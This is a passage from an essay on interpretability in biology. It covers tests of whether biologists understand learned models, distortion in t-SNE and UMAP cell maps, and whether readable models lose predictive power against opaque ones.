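People can answer a "what" question by looking up a fact, but to answer a "why" question they must combine facts into an explanation. To answer a "what if" question, they must apply that explanation to a new case, which Barman and colleagues take as a sign of deeper understanding. They would weight the questions differently and add up the correct answers, so the score would show a degree of understanding. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet.

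Barman and colleagues also revise the test that Krenn and colleagues proposed, in which a referee questions a teacher and a student. They point out that a good teacher could fail it because the student is a bad learner, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong could pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, with different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately.

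Biologists could take such a test before and after working with a learned model. A second group would need to take both tests without the model, since practice alone can raise scores.

"Why" questions are hard to mark in biology because experts often don't know the right answer. *PertReason* (2026) describes a benchmark of explanations of how perturbations affect cells. A biology expert checked 160 of its reference explanations against the literature and judged 58.1 per cent supported, 38.8 per cent uncertain and 3.1 per cent unsupported. Questions about whether a gene's activity goes up or down are easier to mark because a laboratory can measure the answer.

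The benchmark's "what if" questions are about the phenomenon, so if biologists who rely on a learned model get them wrong, the score doesn't show whether they misunderstood the model or the model itself was wrong.

### Why one score is not enough

Suppose researchers write 20 questions about whether a gene's activity will go up or down after a perturbation. A group of biologists studies a learned model, then agrees on an answer to each question without running the model. Their answers match the model's predictions on 16 questions and the laboratory results on 12.

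Someone guessing by coin toss would get 16 or more right only about 0.6 per cent of the time, but 12 or more about 25 per cent of the time. The biologists have therefore shown that they can follow the model, but have given hardly any evidence that they understand the cell. Reporting only the 16 would make the model look like a success, while reporting only the 12 might lead a researcher to conclude that the model was unreadable and try to simplify it, which wouldn't help if its predictions were wrong.

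The same two scores can come from a good model or a bad one:

| Model's own score | Group's correct answers where it agreed with the model | Group's correct answers where it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 12 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| 8 of 20 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 4 |

Suppose biologists who have seen a model correctly answer 12 of 20 questions about laboratory results. If the model was right on 16, they would have done better to copy its answers. If it was right on only eight, they caught at least four of its 12 mistakes. Researchers can find the model's score by comparing its predictions with the laboratory's results, which requires no human subjects. They also need a comparison group that never sees the model, because biologists may already know some of the answers.

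### How t-SNE and UMAP place cells

Maps of single cells are a good test case. Biologists use them constantly, and researchers can compare a map with the measurements behind it.

To make a flat map of cells, a laboratory first measures how much RNA each cell has from each of thousands of genes. Researchers treat these measurements as the cell's position in a space with one dimension per gene. A standard method called principal component analysis, or PCA, reduces them to a few dozen weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. A program, usually UMAP, then links each cell to its nearest neighbours and draws all the cells on the map. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* calls the whole sequence the *de facto* standard.

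UMAP gives each pair of cells a strength w between 0 and 1, which is high if their gene activity is similar. Each pair also has a strength v on the map, which falls as the points move apart. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* explains that UMAP arranges the points to minimise the cross-entropy between the two sets of strengths. In a simplified form, this is the sum over all pairs of

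w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))

The sum gets larger if the map separates similar cells or puts unrelated ones together. For two unrelated cells, w is 0 and the penalty is −log(1 − v), which is 0.69 when v is 0.5, but only 0.01 when v is 0.01 and 0.001 when v is 0.001. Once two groups are well apart, moving them further apart hardly changes the total, so the size of the gap means little. An older program, t-SNE, uses a different formula but also mainly keeps neighbours together. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from the distances between cell types, and notes that rerunning either program can change the layout.

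Lawrence and colleagues count these maps as aids to understanding because they compress the data and let people reason about it qualitatively. A biologist might see eight groups of cells and label each one using genes typical of known cell types. The biologist may also infer that two neighbouring groups are closely related, or that the cells forming a bridge between them are changing from one type to the other. People find the maps easy to read, but these inferences may still be false.

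### How much the maps distort

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared maps with the data behind them. For each cell, they listed its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data and its 30 nearest neighbours on the map. They scored the mismatch as

1 − (cells on both lists) / (different cells on the two lists combined)

If the lists share 14 cells, they contain 46 different cells in total, and the score is about 0.7. The average score for t-SNE and UMAP maps was consistently above 0.7, so more than half of a typical cell's neighbours on the map were not among its nearest neighbours in the data.

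The maps were also unreliable in showing how close cell types were to one another. Chari and Pachter ranked the types by closeness, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the data. In one data set, they found more than two million small groups in which every cell was equally far from every other. The distances were small in some groups and large in others, but the map spread out both kinds of group in the same way.

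Some distortion is inevitable because at most three points on a flat page can all be the same distance apart. Chari and Pachter cite a mathematical result showing that keeping all the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20 per cent would take at least 1,842 dimensions.

These distortions can change a biologist's conclusions. Chari and Pachter used two programs to combine two sets of pancreas cells from different laboratory methods. Both programs mixed the cells about equally well in the gene data, but on the UMAP maps one seemed to have succeeded and the other seemed to have failed. A biologist who read both maps correctly could still choose between the programs for a false reason. Chari and Pachter conclude that the maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

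### The elephant

To argue that t-SNE and UMAP maps are arbitrary, Chari and Pachter also wrote Picasso, a program that arranges cells in any shape the user chooses, such as an elephant. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on two measures of how well a map preserves the distances between cell types and the variation within them.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but objected that both measures are about distance. Biologists are often more interested in which cells belong together, and the elephant mixes up the cell types. They predicted each cell's type from its ten nearest neighbours on the map. More than 90 per cent of the predictions were right with t-SNE and UMAP, compared with fewer than 62 per cent with the elephant and a two-dimensional PCA map.

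They also found that fewer than 40 per cent of a cell's neighbours on any of the maps were its true neighbours, which agrees with Chari and Pachter. But on t-SNE and UMAP maps, the false neighbours are usually cells of the same type, so a biologist who uses these maps to identify a cell's type will seldom be wrong.

This test may be circular, because the original researchers assigned the cell types by grouping cells with similar gene activity, and a map that groups similar cells will tend to reproduce those types. To check, Lause and colleagues simulated cells whose true types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. This helps answer the concern, but they gave the simulated cells distinct types. Real cells may change gradually from one type to another, and the simulation doesn't show how a map would treat those.

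The two teams disagree about how much information a map loses. Chari and Pachter found that a cell's neighbours on a map predicted its type less well than its neighbours in higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues found that neighbours on the map predicted type at least as well as neighbours in the full gene data. The teams used different data sets and different numbers of neighbours, so both results may be right.

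Both teams agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should base further calculations on them. Lause and colleagues still recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, provided that researchers then check them in the full data. Their reply addresses only the elephant argument, not the pancreas example.

The evidence supports Lause and colleagues' view that a map can show which cells are of the same type, and Chari and Pachter's view that it does not reliably show how similar two types are. A test of biologists should score questions about cell type and questions about similarity separately, because a single total would hide the difference.

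### Later work on the maps

Maps made with t-SNE and UMAP can also show false paths between groups of cells. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists this as a known fault of both methods, along with exaggerated differences between groups. It describes software that shows users where a map is distorted, so they can keep the map and treat those parts with caution.

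Biologists use a method called RNA velocity to estimate which way each cell's gene activity is changing, and often draw the results as arrows on a map. These arrows can also mislead. *RNA velocity unraveled* reports a test on simulated cells that moved from one known state to another. When the researchers drew the arrows by a non-linear method, many pointed opposite to the direction the cells had actually moved.

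Maps also affect how biologists judge other learned models. Developers of models that predict the effects of perturbations often show their predicted cells overlapping with real ones on a map. *scArchon* finds that the apparent overlap depends on the kind of map, and developers use different kinds. A reader could easily conclude that a model is accurate when the overlap comes from the choice of map.

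Several recent projects have asked biologists about such pictures, but mainly for their opinions:

- For *scellop* (2025), researchers interviewed 14 specialists about the plots they would like to have.
- *MAPLE* (2026) introduces a new mapping method. An expert who explored its map of cells from a developing worm thought it separated the known cell types more clearly than UMAP did.
- In *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies*, researchers familiar with single-cell maps were enthusiastic about a tool for comparing maps, while machine-learning researchers weren't sure what to conclude from it.

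The two groups of researchers in the last project differed, which fits de Regt's view that intelligibility depends on the user. But none of these opinions shows that a biologist would draw true conclusions from a map, and the participants in the highlighting experiment often thought they understood when they didn't.

Few studies have tested how people use low-dimensional maps of data, according to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025). These studies suggest that people tend to ignore what a mapping method was designed to preserve and treat the method as a black box. The review calls for larger studies in which people have a specific question to answer about their data.

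### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools can give scientists illusions of understanding. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may think they are considering every reasonable hypothesis when they are only considering the ones their tools can test. They may also treat a tool as objective and forget that it reflects its builders' choices.

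Single-cell maps could encourage all three illusions. A biologist may think a map explains how cell types are related, even though the gaps between them on the map mean little. Someone who looks for separate clusters may never ask about changes spread across all of them. A map also looks like a direct picture of the data, although it depends on the program and its settings.

Messeri and Crockett give reasons to expect these illusions but don't measure how common they are. The highlighting experiment is some evidence for illusions of explanatory depth, since many people claimed to understand an AI whose decisions they couldn't predict. But those people knew nothing about the subject and had only a few minutes to learn. Biologists might do better because they can recognise an implausible result, or worse because a familiar-looking result makes them less careful.

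### A study that could settle the question

In biology, contests such as CASP test predictions fairly by keeping the answers secret. Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, describe similar contests in many other areas of biology. These contests score computer methods, but researchers could use the same design to score people who have studied a model.

A laboratory would switch off a set of genes, measure the effects and keep the results secret. The researchers would then assign biologists at random to four groups:

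| Group | What its members see |
|---|---|
| 1 | No model |
| 2 | A model's predictions for other perturbations |
| 3 | The same predictions with explanations of them |
| 4 | The same predictions with false explanations that look just as convincing |

Everyone would then predict, without the model, whether particular genes become more or less active in the secret experiments. The researchers would score these answers against both the model's predictions and the laboratory results. They would also ask each person how confident they were, which of the model's predictions looked wrong, and which experiment to do next. The laboratory could then run the suggested experiments to see which group's suggestions were the most informative.

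If people's answers matched laboratory results better when they saw true explanations than when they saw only predictions, that would be strong evidence that following a model helps biologists understand cells. If the explanations only made their answers match the model better, people would have learned about the model and not the cell. If false explanations helped as much as true ones, the benefit would have come from something else, such as paying closer attention. If people who saw only predictions matched the laboratory results as well as those given explanations, that would support the view that scientists can learn from an opaque model.

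The study would need more than one model. Baer and colleagues point out that in their experiment the supposed AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also correct about the task. They suggest varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately. In biology, this would show whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals a mistake, such as a model's reliance on an enzyme's cutting bias. The study should also include a model that is interpretable by design and predicts equally well, to test whether building in readability works better than adding explanations later.

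The main difficulty is finding enough biologists. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points, or just under two questions in 20. The four groups would therefore need 200 biologists who know the relevant kind of cell.

The study would also need many little-known genes, for which both the biologists and the model would have to infer something new. Schwartz and colleagues note that a few human genes have thousands of publications each, while hundreds have none. With a well-studied gene, biologists may remember the answer and the model may have been trained on similar experiments.

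## Whether interpretable structure costs predictive power

To compare built-in readability with explanations added later, researchers need a readable model that predicts as well as an opaque one. Many doubt that such models are common. In *Behavior Learning (BL)*, Ma, Liang and Li (2026) describe a long-standing, unresolved tension between deep networks, which predict well but lack transparency, and readable models, which struggle with complicated patterns.

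### The best accuracy at each level of complexity

Let A(c) be the highest accuracy on new data that any model of complexity c or less can reach. Complexity might mean the number of terms in a formula, or the length of the shortest full description of the model. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) liken a model's interpretability to this length. The length is only a proxy for interpretability, since Räz showed that models become hard to read in several ways.

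A(c), the best score among models with complexity at most c, can't fall as c grows, because raising the limit only adds models. The predictive power lost by staying within the limit is the difference between A's highest value and A(c). Suppose the best one-term formula scores 0.60, the best five-term formula scores 0.84, and the best model of any size scores 0.86. Limiting the formula to one term then loses 0.26, and allowing five terms reduces the loss to 0.02.

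Researchers never observe the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy directly; they see only the models that someone has found. If a readable model predicts as well as the best opaque one, there is no known loss of accuracy from using a readable model on that data set. If it predicts worse, the cause may be a real trade-off or a poor search for readable models.

A large model can also predict less accurately than a small one in practice, because it may overfit. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler therefore describe the trade-off as one between interpretability and *expressivity*, the range of functions a model can represent.

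### Rudin's argument that simple models often exist

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability do not generally conflict. Her argument starts from Breiman's Rashomon effect. If the set of models with nearly the same accuracy is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can understand.

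One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

This argument is probabilistic, so a large set of accurate models could still contain no simple ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, suggest comparing very different algorithms before deciding whether to search for a simple model. If the algorithms all reach about the same accuracy on a data set, a simple model that does as well probably exists.

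Rudin's claim is strongest for data whose variables are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. A single letter of DNA means very little without its neighbours, so a model that starts from raw sequence must first build meaningful variables, which deep networks do well.

But we have no more reason to believe the readable model than its equally accurate rivals, which is a problem for anyone who wants insight. Ma and colleagues make a related complaint that most existing interpretable methods allow several different interpretations of the same predictions.

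### One curve in place of many interactions

In some cases a readable model looks inaccurate only because it measures effects on the wrong scale. Suppose that a laboratory measures the fraction of a protein's molecules that are folded, and that this fraction depends on the protein's stability, s:

measured value = 1/(1 + e^−s)

The original protein has s = 4, and each of three mutations lowers s by 2. The numbers are invented.

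| Mutations | Stability (s) | Measured value | Prediction from adding the measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.780 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.678 |

Each mutation lowers the protein's stability by the same amount, whether or not the other is present, but the S-shaped curve turns these equal steps in stability into unequal steps in the measurement. A single mutation lowers the measured value by 0.101, so a biologist who adds two such losses expects 0.780. The measured value is actually 0.500, and the biologist may wrongly conclude that the mutations make each other worse. This would be a case of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present.

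The difference greatly affects the model's size. A protein with 100 sites has 19 possible replacements at each, so a model with one term per mutation has 1,900 terms. Including every pairwise interaction adds 1,786,950 terms, because there are 4,950 pairs of sites and 19 × 19 = 361 combinations of replacements at each pair. If the S-shaped curve accounts for the apparent interactions, the biologist can leave out all the pairwise terms.

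Otwinowski (2018), in *Biophysical inference of epistasis and the effects of mutations on protein stability*, fitted a simple model to experimental measurements of GB1, a small part of a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. The model assumed that each molecule is unfolded, folded but unbound, or bound. It gave every mutation one effect on the energy of folding and another on the energy of binding, and added these effects across mutations with no interactions between them. The model still explained much of the epistasis in the measured binding, and the epistasis it left unexplained pointed to parts of the protein that change shape.

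### How simple proteins are

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, extended the idea to 20 data sets in which laboratories had measured many combinations of mutations. Most earlier analyses described each variant by how it differs from one natural sequence. Park and colleagues instead started from the average of all the variants:

1. The effect of an amino acid at a site is the average measurement of all the variants that have it, minus the overall average.
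2. The effect of a pair of amino acids is whatever remains of their average after adding up their separate effects. Larger groups work the same way.
3. The sum of these effects is a score, s, and an S-shaped curve turns s into the predicted measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, the lowest and highest values that the experiment can register.

Single effects, pairwise effects and the curve together explained a median of 96 per cent of the variation between variants, and more than 92 per cent in every data set. A tiny share of the possible terms accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. An opaque model, however flexible, could therefore explain at most the remaining 4 per cent in a typical data set, and some of that will be measurement noise.

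In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (2024), Dupic, Phillips and Desai, who had produced some of the original data sets, objected to an early version of the paper. Their simplest example has two sites with two options each. Three of the four variants have a measured value of 0, and the double mutant has a value of 1.

If effects are measured relative to the natural sequence, neither mutation does anything alone, so the whole effect is an interaction. If they are measured relative to the average, 0.25, each site and the interaction change the value by 0.25 up or down, and the two single-site effects account for two thirds of the variation. Both descriptions reproduce all four measurements exactly, but a biologist will call the protein entirely epistatic after reading the first and mostly additive after reading the second.

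Dupic and colleagues also show that when each site has two options, as in 12 of the 20 data sets, the method gives the same predictions as the regressions that most of the original studies used. Park and colleagues reply that when such a regression leaves out the higher interactions, its terms lose their intended meaning. In the example with four variants, a regression without the interaction attributes 67 per cent of the variation to the two mutations, although neither has any effect on its own in the natural sequence.

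Dupic and colleagues also dispute the S-shaped curve. In many of the data sets the measured quantity is already a free energy, the scale on which effects should add up, so they see no biochemical reason to apply the curve and think that doing so can misrepresent the biology. Park and colleagues answer that every instrument has a lowest and a highest reading, which makes the scale nonlinear whatever it measures. For one antibody, Dupic and colleagues found that a model with interactions among up to five sites predicted held-out variants best. In their later *Response to “Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple”*, Park and colleagues maintain that such interactions contribute negligibly in all 20 data sets.

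Two descriptions that make the same predictions are equally accurate, so much of this dispute has no bearing on whether interpretable structure reduces predictive power. The dispute matters more for insight, because a biologist who reads "no interaction" in one of these models needs to know which baseline and which curve produced that result.

A model with high average accuracy can also fail on the cases that matter most. A protein engineer may be looking for a rare combination of mutations that works unusually well, and that combination may be one of the few that depend on a complicated interaction. *Study Reveals Simplified Rules for Predicting Protein Behavior* (AZoLifeSciences, 2024) reports a similar limit in another study of protein stability, by Faure and colleagues, which didn't capture interactions among three or more mutations. Researchers who studied SH3 domains, a common protein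 part, are more optimistic. In *one billion year old rules of protein stability revealed* (2025), Albert Escobedo compares the domains' stability to Lego rather than Jenga, because a single change seldom brings down the whole structure and scientists can predict when it will.

A harder test is to train a model on variants with few mutations and use it to predict variants with more. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) sets up this test for protein models on a well-known GB1 data set, which covers 149,361 of the 160,000 possible combinations of amino acids at four sites. Only 2,243 of the possible combinations have two mutations or fewer. A model trained on those would have to predict nearly all the others, and an additive model and a deep network could be compared on equal terms.

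### Networks wired from pathway maps

Nobody can write down a short formula as a starting point for modeling a whole cell. Some researchers have instead tried to make a deep network interpretable by connecting its units according to existing biological knowledge.

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DCell, a model that predicts how fast yeast grows when certain genes are missing. Its units are arranged to follow a catalogue of 2,526 cell components and processes. Each gene feeds only into the units for the processes it takes part in, and those feed into units for broader processes. After training on several million combinations of genes, DCell predicted growth nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements.

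P-NET, from *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby and colleagues, 2021), uses the same idea to distinguish primary prostate tumours from advanced ones. Data from about 1,000 patients enter through a layer representing genes and pass through layers representing pathways. Elmarakeby and colleagues reported that P-NET did better than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, particularly when trained on few patients. They also studied *MDM4*, one of the genes it ranked highly, in laboratory experiments.

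These results suggested that biological structure could improve predictions as well as make them easier to interpret. But a pathway map puts a network's connections in biologically sensible places and also removes most of them. Removing connections reduces overfitting whether or not the remaining ones make biological sense.

Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the same number of connections and shuffling where they go. Caranzano and colleagues did this in *Sparsity is all you need* (2025) for 15 published models whose code was available. The shuffled versions generally predicted as well as the originals, and in three cases they predicted better. The shuffled versions could also identify genes relevant to the disease.

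Restricting the network's connections to a pathway map lowers its accuracy little or not at all in these tasks, but the same is true of restricting them to arbitrary connections. The map may be too incomplete or noisy to help, or the tasks may be easy enough to solve in many ways. Either way, high accuracy is not evidence that the labels are right, because the network would have predicted about as well if the unit labelled "DNA repair" had been wired to any other set of genes.

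### Simple baselines for predicting perturbations

A complex model that has learned something useful about cells should at least beat a simple rule at predicting the effects of changing a gene in the laboratory. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested this in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* by comparing five foundation models and two other deep networks with rules that anyone can follow.

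The first data set came from human leukaemia cells in which a laboratory had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 gene pairs. The team trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then used them to predict the effects of the other half. It repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs. One simple rule predicts no change. Another, the additive rule, adds the effects of the two genes. For example, if one gene in a pair raises a third gene's activity by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and the other raises it by 0.5, the rule predicts a rise of 1.5.

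All seven deep models had larger errors than the additive rule, which uses no data on pairs. The additive rule assumes that there are no interactions, so the deep models could have improved on it by predicting them. But none of them identified interactions better than the rule that predicts no change.

The team also tested predictions for genes whose perturbations were not in the training data, in two types of cell. No deep model consistently beat a linear model, or even a rule that predicts the average of the perturbations in the training data. A linear model did best when its numbers for each gene came from perturbation experiments in the other type of cell, which suggests that the right kind of data helped more than a complex model did.

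Other researchers have questioned how such comparisons measure error. Suppose that switching off a gene changes 10 genes by 2 units each and leaves 990 others alone. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 10 × 2² = 40. A model that predicts half of each real change, but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 990 genes, has an error of 10 × 1² + 990 × 0.2² = 49.6. Its score is worse, even though it identifies the right 10 genes and the no-change prediction identifies none. If the score counts only the 10 genes that changed, the model's error is 10 and the no-change prediction's is still 40.

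Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) make this kind of objection in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, arguing that some common measures hardly distinguish good predictions from uninformative ones. On measures that do, deep models beat baselines that predict the average or no change. These baselines are weaker than the additive rule, so the finding doesn't overturn the result for pairs of genes.

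Standard scores can also overstate how well the models predict. Cells often respond to any perturbation in some of the same ways, for instance through stress, so a model can score well by predicting that shared response every time. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found this problem in ten data sets and concluded that predicting the specific effect of perturbing an untested gene is much harder than standard scores suggest.

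Interpretable models predict nearly as well as opaque ones in both the protein and the perturbation data, but for different reasons. In the protein data, an interpretable model explains almost everything, so an opaque one can add little. In the 2025 perturbation data, none of the models predicted interactions well. A simple rule that matches a poor network is not evidence that cells are simple, and a better model or a larger data set could still reveal a large gap in accuracy.

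Developers don't always compare their models with simpler ones. The Arc Institute's MULTI-evolve uses protein language models and neural networks to predict the effects of combining many mutations from measurements of single mutations and pairs. A commentary on preLights objects that the paper has no straightforward comparison with an additive model, and that without one readers can't tell how much the networks learned about interactions between mutations.

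### Very small models of animal behaviour

Psychologists have long written short formulas for how animals learn from rewards. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options that pay off with different probabilities. A standard formula assigns each option a value and raises it a little each time that option pays off. Large recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from one choice to the next, often predict the animal's choices better than these formulas, but people can't easily tell how.

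In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks of one to four units on the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. These networks predicted choices better than the standard formulas and about as well as larger networks.

A network with one unit stores a single number, which might represent how strongly the animal leans towards the left option. Each trial has four possible outcomes: left or right, with or without a reward. For each outcome, researchers can plot how much the number changes against its current value. The four curves fully describe how the model's memory changes, and a psychologist can use them to see, for example, whether a reward has less effect on an animal that already prefers the rewarded option.

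In *Discovering symbolic cognitive models from human and animal behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the formulas as short computer programs. The system tests each program on recorded choices, keeps the better ones and prompts the language model to improve them. In data from three species, the best programs predicted choices more accurately than the best models researchers had written by hand.

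These are the clearest cases in which a readable model loses almost no predictive power compared with a large network or with earlier readable models. They also show that the apparent loss came partly from inadequate search, because the standard formulas predicted less well than large networks for years while better small models remained unfound.

The tasks favour small models, though. An animal choosing between two options needs to remember little, and its choices are partly random, which limits how well any model can predict them. A model with one or two numbers would be much worse at predicting the behaviour of an animal foraging in a forest.

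### A simulated fish with a known circuit

With real animals, nobody can check whether a readable program matches what happens in the brain. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, avoided this problem with a simulated zebrafish larva in which they knew every connection. When a real larva sees the scene around it move, it turns and swims to keep its place. The simulated fish has a circuit, based on experiments, that produces the same reflex.

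Lueckmann and colleagues recorded 36 groups of simulated neurons while the fish watched moving stripes. There were four patterns of movement, and they kept one of them entirely out of training. A language model then wrote hundreds of candidate models in the programming language Python, each building on earlier attempts. The search rewarded only accurate predictions of neural activity under the three familiar patterns. They ran it in two ways:

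- **Without constraints**, the language model could write any model that predicts each moment from the one before.
- **With a wiring diagram**, it also received a description of the circuit's layers and a list of which neurons connect to which. The list didn't include how strong the connections were, or whether they excite or inhibit.

On familiar patterns, the best unconstrained model's error was almost ten times lower than that of leading forecasting methods. Its predictions were much worse on the new pattern because it had relied on correlations specific to the patterns it had seen. Although the model was written as code, it wasn't readable, because it made its predictions with 256 internal numbers that match nothing in the circuit.

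The best model with the wiring diagram generalized much better to the new pattern. Its estimates of which connections excite, which inhibit, and their relative strengths also had less than a thirtieth of the other model's error. Comparing the 50 best models from each search led to the same conclusion.

In this experiment, biological structure improved the predictions that mattered, while the pathway maps for cancer did no better than random ones. One likely reason is that the fish's wiring diagram was correct, because the researchers took it from the simulation, whereas maps of real pathways have gaps and errors. Another is that Caranzano and colleagues mostly measured accuracy on data like the training data, where shortcuts work. Repeating the fish experiment with a shuffled wiring diagram would help distinguish these explanations.

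Some evidence also comes from real brains. Lueckmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sourmpis and colleagues in which models with biological constraints performed better than generic networks when experimenters used light to switch neurons on or off.

The fish example also shows how a true model can predict poorly. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the circuit's actual equations without the fish's visual input, and the equations predicted worse than a rule that activity stays at its average. Without that input, the true circuit settles to rest, but activity in the real recordings continued because the fish was still watching the stripes. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have rejected the correct mechanism. A mechanistic model of a cell that predicts poorly may therefore be missing an input, rather than being wrong or too simple.

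### Mechanistic models written by AI

Scientists can also ask an AI to repair a mechanistic model that they already have. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, developed a method called ModelSMC for this. It keeps a collection of candidate simulators, each a computer program, and repeats three steps:

1. It drops candidates that fit the data badly and copies those that fit well.
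2. It leaves some candidates unchanged and has a language model rewrite the others, using feedback on how they performed.
3. It runs each new program with many settings and estimates how probable the real data would be if that program were true.

The result is a weighted collection of mechanisms, which lets a scientist see which hypotheses the data support and which remain open.

In one test, the team took a published simulator of how the kidney regulates potassium and removed the part describing aldosterone, a hormone involved in the process. To restore it, they had measurements at only five time points for each of four diets. In every run, the method settled on a small family of feedback mechanisms close to the one they had removed.

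In another, they started from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the standard description of how a neuron fires, and ten recordings of real neurons. The method had to identify which ion channels were missing from the model. In nine of ten runs, the best-supported additions included a slow potassium current, the M-type, which helped the model reproduce how a neuron's firing changes during a long stimulus. The data weren't enough to determine which second channel, if any, should be added with it.

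Biologists can read these additions as hypotheses about particular molecules, and could test the second one by blocking the M-type current. But both mechanisms were already in the literature, so the language model may have reproduced them from its training data. Wahl and colleagues ask whether such systems find new mechanisms or mainly rediscover known ones, but do not answer the question. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) describes a similar method, which its developers have tested only on artificial data.

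The study by Wahl and colleagues can't show whether readable models predict less well than opaque ones, because it excluded opaque predictors from the comparison as not mechanistic. ModelSMC did about as well as other ways of writing simulators with AI. A version that followed a single candidate had slightly better typical scores on all three tasks, so the main advantage of keeping several candidates is that it shows the alternatives.

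Three members of the team, Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl, present a wider programme in Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), with separate steps for constraining, building and interpreting models. A separate interpretation step is sensible because ModelSMC's simulators can be hundreds of lines long.

### Where a cost remains

Readable models still fall well short in some parts of biology. No short set of rules comes close to AlphaFold2 at predicting protein structures, and McGeary's team relied on a neural network to predict microRNA binding. Rebner, Mittelstät and colleagues (2026) explain more generally in *Artificial intelligence in bioanalytics* that fully mechanistic models often struggle with complex living systems because scientists understand only some of the mechanisms and can't easily measure the quantities in the equations.

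Part of the gap may come from easy tests. For example, AlphaFold3's large lead over a physics-based program at placing ligands may be smaller on altered binding sites like those Masters and colleagues tested.

Researchers can sometimes confine the trade-off between interpretability and predictive power to one part of a model. Rebner and colleagues recommend "grey-box" models, in which known equations provide the main structure and a learned component covers what nobody can yet write equations for. The microRNA model has this form.

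To measure the loss of predictive power properly, researchers would need to plot accuracy against interpretability for every kind of model on the same task. They could choose a large perturbation data set and give each team the same inputs, training data and computing time. Some teams would build opaque models. Others would use AI to search for the most accurate model with at most 10, 100 or 1,000 terms, so that the results of a weak search weren't mistaken for a loss of accuracy caused by interpretable structure. Each biologically structured model would be paired with a version whose biological structure had been shuffled.

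The test data would include combinations of genes and cell types that no team had seen. Repeating each experiment would show how accurate any model could be, and the organisers would choose the error measure in advance. They would also ask biologists to predict how the readable models would behave on new cases, because a formula with 1,000 terms may be no easier to follow than a neural network.

If the curve flattened early and close to the limit set by the repeats, biologists could have readable models of that system with almost no loss of predictive power. If it kept rising despite a thorough search, readable models would predict less well, at least with the methods available. If it flattened far below the limit, the experiment would show only that nobody can predict the system yet.

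## Whether what is read out describes the cell or only the model

When no readable model predicts well enough, biologists have to interpret an opaque one. The interpretation can misdescribe the model, for example by giving a high score to a gene that hardly affects the prediction. It can also describe the model accurately but mislead biologists about the cell, if the model relies on a correlation that isn't causal.

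Suppose that genes A and B are either both on or both off in every cell of a data set. A third gene, C, has an activity of 10 when they are on and 0 when they are off. Three models fit these data perfectly (A and B count as 1 when on and 0 when off):

| Model | Both on | Both off | A off, B on |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 10A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C = 10B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C = 5A + 5B | 10 | 0 | 5 |

An attribution that credits B in the first model is wrong about the model, which a researcher can discover by changing B in the input and seeing that the prediction stays the same. An attribution that credits A is right about the model, but it is wrong about the cell if B is the gene that controls C. As with the marker protein that rose and fell with the activator, neither held-out accuracy nor closer study of the model will reveal this mistake, so someone has to switch off A alone in the cell and measure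 C.

BPNet's rule that Sox2 helps Nanog bind passed a test in living cells. The nucleosome model did learn the cutting bias of the enzyme MNase, but that bias was a property of the experiment, not of the cell.

### How scGPT and Geneformer learn

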